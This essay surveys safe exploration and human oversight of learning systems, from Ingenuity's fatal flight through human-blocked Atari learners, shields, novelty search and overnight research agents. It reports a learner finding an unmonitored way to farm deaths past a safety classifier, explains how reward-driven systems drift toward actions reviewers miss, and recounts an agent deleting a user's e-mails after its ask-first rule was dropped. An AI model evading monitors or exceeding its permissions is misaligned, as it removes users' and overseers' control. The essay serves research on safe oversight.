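Nobody on Earth could have saved the flight once it began to go wrong. Even with the planets at their closest, a warning and a reply would have taken eight minutes, and the helicopter would have been on the ground well before then. The team regained contact only the next day, and pictures showing the damage arrived six days after the flight. Requiring human approval during the flight would have been useless, because a helicopter can't hover until the next day's plan arrives. A rover that loses its position can stop, but Ingenuity's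 fallback was to land, and landing safely depended on the same navigation system that had failed.

People could have made a difference before take-off. On 22 December 2023, four weeks earlier, Ingenuity had photographed the widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless ground it had yet flown over (JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024)). The team knew how the camera worked and could have ruled out flying over such ground, as the rover's planners rule out driving on sand. But the helicopter had survived that flight, and a rule against everything outside the original design might have ended a very productive mission much earlier. Such a rule would also have come late by Flight 72, because Ingenuity was already among the ripples and any flight had to begin over them.

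## Learning by trial and error with a person blocking dangerous moves

The software that steers Perseverance follows rules that engineers wrote and tested on Earth, but other programs learn from the results of their own actions. In reinforcement learning, a program (the learner) observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect more reward in future. A program learning the video game Pong starts by moving its paddle more or less at random and gradually favours the moves that win points. It has to try a move to find out what the move does, so it can't learn without exploration.

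Learning by trial and error does no harm in a video game, where the learner can lose a million times and start again. A robot that learns the same way could injure somebody on its first day, when it has learned the least about what its movements do. A person could watch and block the dangerous moves, but learning often takes millions of steps.

### Why some mistakes never average out

Researchers often judge a learner by its regret, the reward it has lost compared with a good reference policy. The usual guarantee is that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 bad moves before it masters a task and loses one point for each. That averages 0.1 points per step over 10,000 steps, but only 0.0001 over 10 million. The early mistakes hardly matter in the long run, as long as the learner can recover from each of them.

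*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which a learner can't recover from a mistake. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes the two beforehand. A learner that picks the wrong one loses about a point of reward at every later step, so its average regret stays near one however long it runs. No learning method can guarantee a good result in this problem.

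Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the learner can recover from any state, or that somebody resets it regularly. Another approach compares the learner only with the best it could still do from its current position, so a learner permanently trapped in a bad state would be rated as performing perfectly.

Averages also hide how small risks add up. A learner with a 0.1% risk of disaster at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one.

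### Four hours of watching Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could prevent every catastrophe while an AI system learned, and then hand that job to a machine. They treated one outcome in each of three Atari games as a catastrophe.

For the first four to four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner proposed a catastrophic move, the researcher substituted a safe one, and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to imitate these decisions. The classifier took over the blocking while the learner played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

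| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | With no blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | More than 10,000, or about 50 per 10,000 frames | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

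The result in Road Runner is a fiftyfold improvement, but there were still about 100 deaths in a million frames, which would be unacceptable if each death were a real accident.

Blocking didn't seem to hurt the scores. The learners with blocking improved faster and scored much higher than learners that were penalized for catastrophes but could still cause them. However, that comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary learner with no penalties would have scored. Saunders and colleagues also don't report how often the classifier blocked safe moves, although they set it to block too much rather than too little.

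The learners that faced only penalties never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because a learner that had avoided the forbidden zone for a long time could forget what it had learned about the zone as it trained on other situations. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%. The classifier therefore had to stay on permanently, even if the learner had a good record during training.

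Road Runner exposed a different weakness. Learners often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, where they can earn more points than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier apparently had too few examples of that position to recognise the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level without blocking.

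The researchers checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and trained it again. The average death rate fell to a twentieth of what it had been. Even so, the same problem could arise with any automated reviewer, including one for coding agents, if the system under review learns from its rewards. If the system gets more reward whenever a dangerous action gets through, ordinary trial and error will lead it towards the dangerous actions the reviewer misses, even if it has no information about the reviewer.

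The experiment was also easier than many real tasks. In all three games, the person could prevent the catastrophe by changing the move just before it happened. By contrast, the error that loses a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. To prevent such errors, the person would have to play well, not just recognise immediate danger.

### How much human time it takes

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the human labour. The person must watch until the classifier has enough examples to learn from, so the total time is

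C = t × N,

where t is the average time the person spends on each observation and N is the number of observations. Most observations are harmless, but the classifier also needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, n. If one observation in every ρ is catastrophic, the person must watch N = ρ × n of them, which gives

C = t × ρ × n.

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one in 166 observations was catastrophic, and the classifier needed 120 catastrophic examples. The person's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

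That was cheap only because a beginner makes so many dangerous moves. After about 200,000 frames, the learner had mostly stopped trying to enter the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a learner that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken far longer:

| Situation in Pong | Observations per catastrophic one (ρ) | Human time |
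|---|---|---|
| A beginner, as in the experiment | 166 | 4.4 hours |
| A learner that is already careful | 100,000 | 111 days |
| The same careful learner, if the person watches only the riskiest 1% of frames | 1,000 | 27 hours |

The 111 days are round-the-clock work. In eight-hour shifts, the work would take 333 days, even for a rule as simple as "don't go near the bottom of the screen". The person would see a dangerous move about once every 22 hours of watching, conditions close to those in which Uber's operator looked away from the road. The formula leaves out this loss of attention, so collecting reliable examples would probably take more human time than it predicts.

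Some catastrophes are rare because they are hard to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learner might need 100 million frames to visit every room with a dangerous ledge, and the researchers estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch them all. At 0.8 seconds a frame, that would be about two and a half years without a break.

The last row of the table is an illustration, but it shows why selective watching is attractive. Selective watching depends on software that can tell which frames are risky, and a new kind of danger that the software overlooks will reach neither the person nor the classifier. Saunders and colleagues also suggest seeking out catastrophes in a simulation, which lowers ρ, and designing classifiers that need fewer examples, which lowers n. If the task can wait, the system could block any unfamiliar action and let a person judge it later.

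Later methods learn more from each intervention. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy that has already learned from human demonstrations. The learner can then train on what the safe policy did. In robotics, HIL-SERL also saves the movements a person makes when taking over, so the robot learns the right action as well as that its own was wrong.

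These methods reduce the number of examples needed more than the human attention needed. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the human operator still generally has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper proposes giving all three jobs to a second program that learns alongside the robot. A person would still have to be ready for that program's mistakes, especially early on.

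### Why perfect exploration is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a learner with one very ambitious guarantee cannot explore safely on its own, however clever it is.

The guarantee is strong asymptotic optimality, which means that in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the learner eventually does as well as possible from its current position. A learner can meet this standard even after falling into a trap, because it only has to do as well as possible from there.

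The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption, which is that no course of action in the learner's real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some point the learner never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it ends up unable to destroy itself.

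Suppose a learner has jumped off a ledge ten times, gained nothing and never jumps again. Another possible environment would have looked the same so far, but in it the eleventh jump leads to maximal rewards forever. The guarantee covers that environment too, and a learner that never jumped again would violate it by missing those rewards forever. The learner must therefore jump an eleventh time, and the same argument then applies to the twelfth jump.

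The learner has to keep trying every action in every recurring situation. If each jump has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving 10,000 jumps is less than 0.005%.

The contradiction depends on the No Heaven Assumption, because a learner that already had nearly maximal rewards forever would lose nothing by ignoring the ledge. The paper adds that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time explore in this dangerous way even where the assumption fails. It also proves a slightly weaker version of the theorem for learners that only approach the best performance on average.

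The theorem doesn't establish when the destruction would happen, and it could come long after anyone has stopped using the machine. "Incapacitated" is also an interpretation of the mathematics. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a chess program that can't destroy itself isn't disabled in any ordinary sense, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer bring about its own destruction.

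The simplest way around the theorem is to give up the guarantee. One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never tested it. A learner can likewise weigh the likely gain against the risk and stop exploring. It may miss something valuable, but the theorem no longer applies to it. Most practical learners don't have the guarantee anyway, so the theorem is mainly a reason not to aim for it.

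### Asking only when a situation is unfamiliar

Another approach is to let someone who already knows the dangers do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed a learner called Mentee that sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot from watching. Because it has only a limited amount to learn, the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

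In a test, Mentee moved through a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of its steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, the safety applies only to Mentee's exploration. Mentee could still choose a disastrous action by itself if it wrongly believed that the action was good.

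Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set a stricter goal. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the learner never observes. The product of these probabilities is the learner's chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as runs get longer, while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of steps.

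Without further assumptions, a learner that can ask a mentor only a limited number of questions cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe. The range of possible situations may split into many small sections, with the safe action in one giving no clue about the next. If there are many more sections than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but with so many wrong guesses, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

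Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. Advice must also carry over to similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a there. The constant L limits how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations grow less alike. If L is 0.1 and two situations are 0.01 apart, applying advice from one situation to the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points.

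The method has four steps:

1. The learner uses the mentor's past answers to predict what the mentor would do now.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor's answer was that same action.
3. If that situation is too different, or there isn't one, it asks the mentor.
4. Otherwise it acts by itself, apart from occasional random questions that improve its predictions.

The predictions keep the number of wrong actions down, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each wrong action can be. The share of steps that need help shrinks because each answer from the mentor also covers similar situations. If each situation is described by a single number between 0 and 1 and only one action is involved, ten answers are enough to put every situation within 0.1 of one the mentor has dealt with. After that, the system asks only the random questions, which make up a smaller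 share of the steps in a longer run.

### High reward without a second chance

A learner can avoid catastrophe without being useful, as a robot that never moves usually does. The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues covers learners that must also earn reward, in environments where some actions are irreversible, situations may never repeat exactly and nobody resets the learner. It compares the learner's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner ends up in Hell, the learner is still compared with the mentor in Heaven, even if it then does as well as anyone could in Hell.

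The proof divides the learner's loss into two parts, one from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have reached and one from choosing worse actions once there. Together they are at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret, here defined as the extra risk summed over all T steps. If this regret is 0.02, the learner loses at most about 0.02 points per step on average, where the maximum reward is one point per step.

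Both the average loss and the share of steps with questions eventually fall towards zero, but slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. With n such numbers, the main factor in both bounds after T steps is T to the power −1/(2n + 2). Over a million steps, this factor is about 3% for n = 1, 18% for n = 3 and 53% for n = 10. These figures leave out other factors in the bounds, so they don't predict how often a real system would ask. But they show why the authors don't consider the method ready for practical use, since a camera image takes thousands of numbers to describe.

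The guarantees also depend on the mentor's behavior. If the mentor is wrong, the learner is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor, and this guarantee is worthless if the mentor always causes a catastrophe eventually. A single wrong answer can also affect many later steps, because the learner reuses it in similar situations without asking again. By contrast, the robotaxi in Austin that received a wrong "No" about a school bus used that answer only once.

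In both papers, the mentor answers before the learner has to act, so the guarantees don't apply if the answer comes too late. The learner could use a safe fallback while it waits, but someone must have confirmed beforehand that the fallback is safe in unfamiliar situations, since those are when the learner would use it.

Without a mentor, the Heaven or Hell problem returns. The paper suggests that a learner might become more cautious after bad but survivable experiences, as people do after food poisoning, and leaves the idea to future work.

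Even a perfect mentor can't help if the learner fails to detect when it should ask. The proofs assume the learner can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Recognising unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem in machine learning, and a learner that misclassifies a new danger as a familiar situation will act on the wrong advice without asking the mentor.

### What safety limits cost the learner

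Many researchers use a fixed constraint instead of a person. A common one is a shield, a program that checks each action against a model of the environment and blocks those whose estimated risk is too high. Because the shield works during learning, it can prevent accidents that a penalty would only discourage.

In principle, such a limit need not lower the final score. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if it could lead to a state with no guaranteed way to stay safe. The filter acts as part of the learner's environment, so ordinary learning finds the best policy the filter allows. In simulated tests, learners with a filter had no safety violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of learners without one.

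The proof compares the learner with the best safe policy. If a dangerous shortcut would bring more reward, the learner still loses that reward by avoiding it, though the designers presumably want that trade. A filter that is too cautious also blocks safe actions, and the best safe policy may depend on some of them.

Safe learning can take longer even when it reaches the same score. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shielded learner stayed safe throughout training, but in most tasks it reached a good policy slightly later than an unshielded one. The delay was much longer in two tasks where the direct route to the goal was too dangerous. The unshielded learner found that route immediately, while the shielded learner had to discover a bridge or a way around the lava. Running the shield can add only modest computing time. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric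 Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that its shield consistently took less than 15% of training time.

A shield that has to estimate the dangers from experience can limit exploration. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such a shield with one that is given them from the start. The shield that estimated the dangers was generally more cautious, and with some estimation methods the learner reached its goal only along a few narrow paths. In several tasks, rewards also dropped when the shield changed, then recovered as the learner adapted.

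The losses can be much larger if the learner has to infer the limits from examples of expert behaviour. In one test in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), two existing methods cut the safety-violation score by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the baseline reward. The paper's new method balanced safety and reward better, although its reward fell slightly below zero in another task. These learners became safer partly by failing at the task, so reporting the safety-violation score without the reward would be misleading.

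*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, training each for 500 million steps. None performed best overall, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

Their definition of safety is also looser than the one in the Atari experiment. A policy passes if its cost per episode averages below 25 over 128 test episodes. A robot with 127 zero-cost episodes and one with a cost of 1,000 would average about 8 and pass. An average limit is reasonable if the cost represents wear on a motor, but not if it represents injured people. Oh and colleagues make the same objection to average limits in general.

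A shield can rule out individual disasters, but its designers have to know a lot about the environment first. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the expertise and effort needed to build a suitable model have kept shields out of ordinary use. It offers a tool that makes this easier, along with ready-made models for small grid worlds. No one can build such a model for an unexplored place, so the shield has to learn the dangers there as it goes, or the learner needs a person to ask.

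## Novelty search: what is lost when every step must show progress

A shield blocks an action because it is dangerous. Reviewers and scoring programs also reject steps merely because they don't seem to bring the goal any closer. The steps that lead to a good result often look nothing like it, so requiring visible progress at every step can put that result out of reach.

Much of the evidence comes from evolutionary search. A program creates a population of candidates, such as robot controllers, and scores each one, usually by its progress towards a goal. It then makes slightly altered copies of the best scorers and repeats the process. Nobody approves individual steps, but the score works much like an approval gate, because low-scoring candidates leave few or no descendants.

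### A maze where getting closer doesn't help

In this small maze, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall:

```
#########
#.......#
#.#####.#
#.S...#G#
#########
```

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal five squares east of its start. If it heads straight there, it hits a wall two squares from the goal. The route that works takes 11 steps: one west, two north, six east and two south. The first three steps take the robot further from the goal, and it doesn't get closer than the dead end until the tenth. A reviewer who approved only steps that reduced the distance would reject the first step of this route. A reviewer with a map would approve it, but people explore because they don't have a map.

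In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary search is unlikely to solve it in a reasonable time by following its score. Their everyday example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull. To get your fingers out, you first have to push them further in. They also claim, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, that the more ambitious a goal is, the less you can learn from a measure of progress about how to reach it.

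### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's remedy is to stop scoring progress and score novelty instead:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour. In their maze experiments, the description was simply the place where the robot ended up.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and an archive of earlier ones. The novelty score is the average distance to the nearest few.
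3. Make altered copies of the candidates with the highest scores.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Stop when a candidate happens to reach the goal.

The score for a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k,

where d₁ is the distance to the most similar behaviour, d₂ the distance to the next most similar, and so on up to the k-th. In the maze experiments k was 15, and the distance was the squared distance between two end positions.

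Suppose k = 3 and a robot ends at (10, 4), with its nearest neighbours at (10, 2), (13, 4) and (10, 8). The squared distances are 4, 9 and 16, so its score is their mean, 29/3, or about 9.7. Another robot ends in a crowded corner at (2, 2), with neighbours at (2, 3), (3, 2) and (1, 1). Its score is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.3. The archive threshold in the maze experiments started at 6, which would admit the first robot and exclude the second. The first robot is also more likely to have descendants, even if it ended further from the goal than the second.

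Novelty search differs from trying things at random because its archive reduces the reward for repeating old behaviours. Once many robots have ended in the nearest dead end, another robot that ends there scores almost nothing, and only one that ends somewhere else scores well.

### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in two mazes. They ran the same evolutionary program with parents chosen by novelty, by closeness to the goal, or at random. They later removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander off into empty space.

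| Maze | Runs solved by novelty | Runs solved by closeness to the goal | Runs solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

*A dash means that they report no such test. A later passage of the paper gives 4 of 40 instead of 3 for closeness to the goal in the hard maze.*

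Both searches worked in the medium maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, while the goal-driven search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, choosing the robots closest to the goal was no better than choosing at random.

A further test on the hard maze suggests why. When the program described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Two robots in different parts of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the program treated them as the same even if only one was on the way to a solution. A reviewer who sees only a progress score likewise can't distinguish between attempts with the same score.

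The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot with 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Most robots fall over at first. A goal-driven search, which rewards distance, favours the robots that fall the furthest, and this doesn't bring them closer to walking. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, and once it has used up the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for longer to do anything new. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, and those from the goal-driven search averaged 2.88 metres. The furthest any robot walked was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the goal-driven search. Results from novelty search also varied much more, so a single run could still turn out badly.

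Lehman and Stanley invented the method they were testing, but they report that another researcher, Mouret, reproduced the maze result with a different evolutionary program. In his tests, searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, and searching for both novelty and progress found more exact ones.

Novelty search needed about 35,000 attempts for a typical success in the hard maze. Those attempts did no harm because all of these robots were simulated, but a real robot couldn't safely fail that often.

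### The skull that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder, a website where people evolve images and continue from images that others have shared, provides evidence from human choices (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*). The site displays 15 variations, the user picks the ones that appeal, and the program makes new variations of those. The users had no common goal, but together they produced recognisable cars, butterflies, faces and a skull.

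In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley tried to evolve six of these images again on purpose. They used Picbreeder's software but replaced the human user with a program that scored each image by how closely it matched the target. They did 20 runs for each target.

| Target | Generations when users first evolved it | Runs that found it again (of 20) |
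|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Users reached the skull over 74 generations, in which they would have seen about 1,100 images. Each automated run went through up to 4.5 million images without coming close. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the matching program would have given them low scores. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better matching program wouldn't help, because it would give a doughnut an even lower score.

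An automated search failed when it aimed at these images, but the experiment didn't test whether people would fail too. On that question, Woolley and Stanley rely on experience with the site, where users who want a particular picture often get frustrated. They call evolving the skull again from scratch "virtually impossible" even for a person, which is plausible, but they don't report having anyone try it.

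The comparison also favors aimless search more than it appears to. Users made thousands of images without having to find a skull, and the researchers later chose a few striking ones as targets, so the 74 generations exclude all the lines that led elsewhere. Woolley and Stanley accept that the software found the skull only once, but reply that the real achievement is a steady supply of interesting images, whatever they show. That is a good reason to search without a goal if you would be happy with many different discoveries, but a much weaker one if you need a specific result, such as a repair for a program that crashes.

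Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, replaced the user with an AI model that chose whichever images it found interesting. On their measure of visual variety, the human collection scored 0.681 and random choice scored 0.612. The AI model scored 0.614 in the standard setup and 0.665 when they divided the work among 1,000 agents, so having many different choosers seems to have helped.

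Giving the model more memory of its earlier choices had no consistent effect, but one setting lowered the score to 0.512, well below the score for random choice. In a run with that setting, the top-rated images were all soda can lids with perfect ratings. An automated reviewer with fixed preferences can apparently narrow a search even when nobody has set a goal. Earle and colleagues varied noise, memory and the number of agents, but not how strict the limits on acceptable images were, so we can't tell from their results how tight such limits should be.

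### When novelty is a poor guide

Novelty search performed poorly in the hard maze after two walls were removed, which let the robot leave the maze. Outside, the robot can always reach somewhere new by moving in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Goal-driven search did no better there, but the result confirms that a search for novelty alone can continue endlessly without solving the task when there are too many easy ways to produce new behavior.

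Novelty search also gives no reward for improving a solution it has already found. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its best results with an ordinary progress score. And somebody has to decide which differences count. Describing a robot by its end position was a sensible choice for a maze, but it isn't obvious how to describe the behaviour of a new drug or a piece of software.

Many ordinary tasks may not be deceptive enough for any of this to matter. If a program fails eight tests and a change reduces that to five, the change has probably helped. Researchers disagree about how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley cite some who think their field exaggerates its importance, and one who concluded that the only challenging problems are those with some deception. Both views could be right, since most everyday tasks aren't very challenging. A progress requirement is therefore most harmful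 in difficult research, where people also find it hardest to tell whether a step is progress.

### Boundaries that don't ask for progress

A free search can still have limits. In *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, Lehman and Stanley (2010) proposed minimal criteria novelty search, which looks for new behaviour only among candidates that meet a fixed minimum. They took the idea from nature, where every successful species must survive and reproduce but can do so in any way that works.

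The minimum standard can be very low. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes a simulated world called Chromaria, where, to meet it, a creature only has to plant itself somewhere with colours similar to its own. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) drops the novelty archive and relies on a minimum alone, while the mazes evolve alongside the agents that must solve them. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes.

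The hard maze suggests how much a boundary can help. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs when the maze's outer walls were complete, but in only 5 of 100 when two of them were missing. The walls helped only by closing off a large area with nothing useful to find, not by rewarding robots for approaching the goal. A rule that disqualified every robot ending outside the maze would stop the program from rewarding robots for leaving. It wouldn't work quite as well as a wall, because the program would still waste attempts on robots that left.

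A boundary harms the search when it excludes the early, clumsy versions of a good result. Suppose a walking robot had to stay upright for all 15 seconds to qualify. Almost every robot falls at first, so the search would have almost nothing to build on. The rule would be a demand for progress because it requires a skill the search has yet to develop, even though it looks like a safety limit and sets no distance requirement.

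We can apply the same test to the small maze, where "stay inside the outer walls" allows all 11 steps of the correct route but "always get closer to the goal" forbids the first. People who set limits for an exploring system can therefore ask whether the limits would allow a crude first attempt at what they want. A limit that forbids such an attempt when it would do no harm is too tight.

A limit that rules out only harm can still block a useful route, as it did for the shielded learners near the lava. A progress requirement blocks useful routes too, but without preventing any harm.

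### Control against creativity

It is easy to draw a boundary around a maze, because the designers know what is outside. An open-ended search, which keeps producing new kinds of results instead of aiming at one fixed goal, may produce things that nobody thought to exclude. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe this as a tension between creativity and control. They distinguish three things that can come apart:

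- The ideal objective is what the designers really want, including that nobody gets hurt.
- The explicit incentives are what the search rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

An ordinary search tries to reward what its designers want, such as a program's accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is usually a guess about what will stimulate invention. Novelty search solved the hard maze with a reward that did not include the goal, and that reward would not have included safety either.

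The third can also drift from its original incentives. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but people came to pursue food and sex for their own sake, and in rich countries more of them now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Ecoffet and colleagues don't think such drift is always bad. They argue that much of what people value, such as art and justice, exists because people stopped pursuing only survival and reproduction. Designers who held an AI system strictly to its original incentives might prevent good drift as well as dangerous drift.

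The paper compares two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, which might also spread knowledge of how to make biological weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, which would probably slow progress badly. The paper does not claim to identify the best arrangement between the two. The comparison is an argument from analogy, with much less direct support than the finding that progress scores can block solutions in simulated mazes.

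Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, try to make the problem precise. They borrow their definition from Hughes and colleagues (2024), who, by their account, also see open-endedness as key to AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks. Let M_t be what an observer knows at time t, A_t′ the system's output at a later time t′, and L the observer's prediction error. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions. The first is novelty. For any t and t′ there is a still later time t* at which

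E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)],

where E means the expected value. An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore always meet later results that are harder to predict. The second is learnability, which requires that for any t < t′ < t*,

E[L(M_t, A_t*)] > E[L(M_t′, A_t*)].

An observer who has watched for longer predicts better. This excludes television static, which stays unpredictable however long anybody watches it.

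A reviewer therefore can't inspect such a system once and foresee everything it will do. Sheth and colleagues conclude that safety has to be checked continually, and that research on these risks should come before large-scale use. But the definition alone doesn't establish that later results will be harmful. A maze robot that keeps ending up in unexpected corners is unpredictable but safe. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap when discussing human values, saying that their conclusion needs more than novelty and learnability.

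Their real examples are also only distantly related to open-ended search. In one, an AI agent running on software called OpenClaw began deleting a user's e-mails while pursuing an ordinary task. The user had told it to ask first, but this approval gate existed only as an instruction in the agent's working memory, and the software discarded it when that memory filled up. A standing limit on deleting e-mails, enforced by a separate program, would not have depended on the agent's memory.

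Such limits work without predicting what a system will produce, as long as the harm comes from the system's actions. Sheth and colleagues' hypothetical case of automated science is harder. A system that makes many discoveries might eventually make one that helps people create a dangerous biological agent. A sandbox can stop the system from acting on that discovery, but the knowledge itself is dangerous, so somebody still has to examine the results before they leave the sandbox.

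## Research agents that run without step-by-step approval

A research agent uses a language model to choose its changes, whereas novelty search makes them more or less at random. The agent proposes a change, usually to a computer program, runs an experiment, keeps or discards the change depending on the result, and starts again.

Most of these experiments fail, and a failure usually wastes only some computing time. Waiting for a person to approve each one therefore slows the research a lot and prevents little harm, provided the agent can't affect anything outside the experiment.

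### A hundred experiments overnight

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small project in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. It runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). A text file gives the agent its instructions, which *karpathy/autoresearch* outlines:

1. Edit the training program to test an idea.
2. Train the model for five minutes and read the result.
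3. If the result is better, save the change and build on it.
4. If it is worse, restore the previous version.
5. If the program crashes, try a few times to fix it, then give up on the idea.

The agent may edit only one file, train.py, which contains the model's design and training method. According to techntrek (2026), it may not install new software or change the code that loads the data and evaluates the model. These are standing limits, as is the five-minute training time, which the code enforces.

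The only measure of success is validation bits per byte, which shows how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Lower is better. The measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so the agent can compare very different designs.

The instructions also tell the agent never to stop once the loop has begun, not even to ask a person. Verdent, which sells coding software, describes the instruction file as the only human contribution to the running system.

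An eight-hour night has room for 96 five-minute experiments, ignoring the time each one takes to start. If each experiment first needed an answer that took w minutes, the number would fall to 480/(5 + w):

| Time to answer each request | Experiments in eight hours | Experiments lost |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 96 | 0 |
| 16 seconds | 91 | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 48 | 48 |
| 30 minutes | 13 | 83 |
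| Until morning, with the first experiment approved in advance | 1 | 95 |

Hossain's volunteers took roughly 16 seconds to judge an ordinary permission prompt. At that speed, approval would mean only five fewer experiments, but somebody would have to stay up all night to answer a prompt every five minutes. Sixteen seconds is also hardly enough time to judge whether a new training method will work.

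Having a reviewer approve each experiment would save little money. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, a failed five-minute experiment wastes 25 cents, which is less than most engineers earn in a minute. VibeCodeHQ reports that in one run of about 48 hours, the agent found about 20 changes that improved the model. Up to 576 experiments fit in that time, so perhaps one in 29 succeeded. A reviewer would have had to recognise those few in advance, but people run experiments because they can't predict which changes will work.

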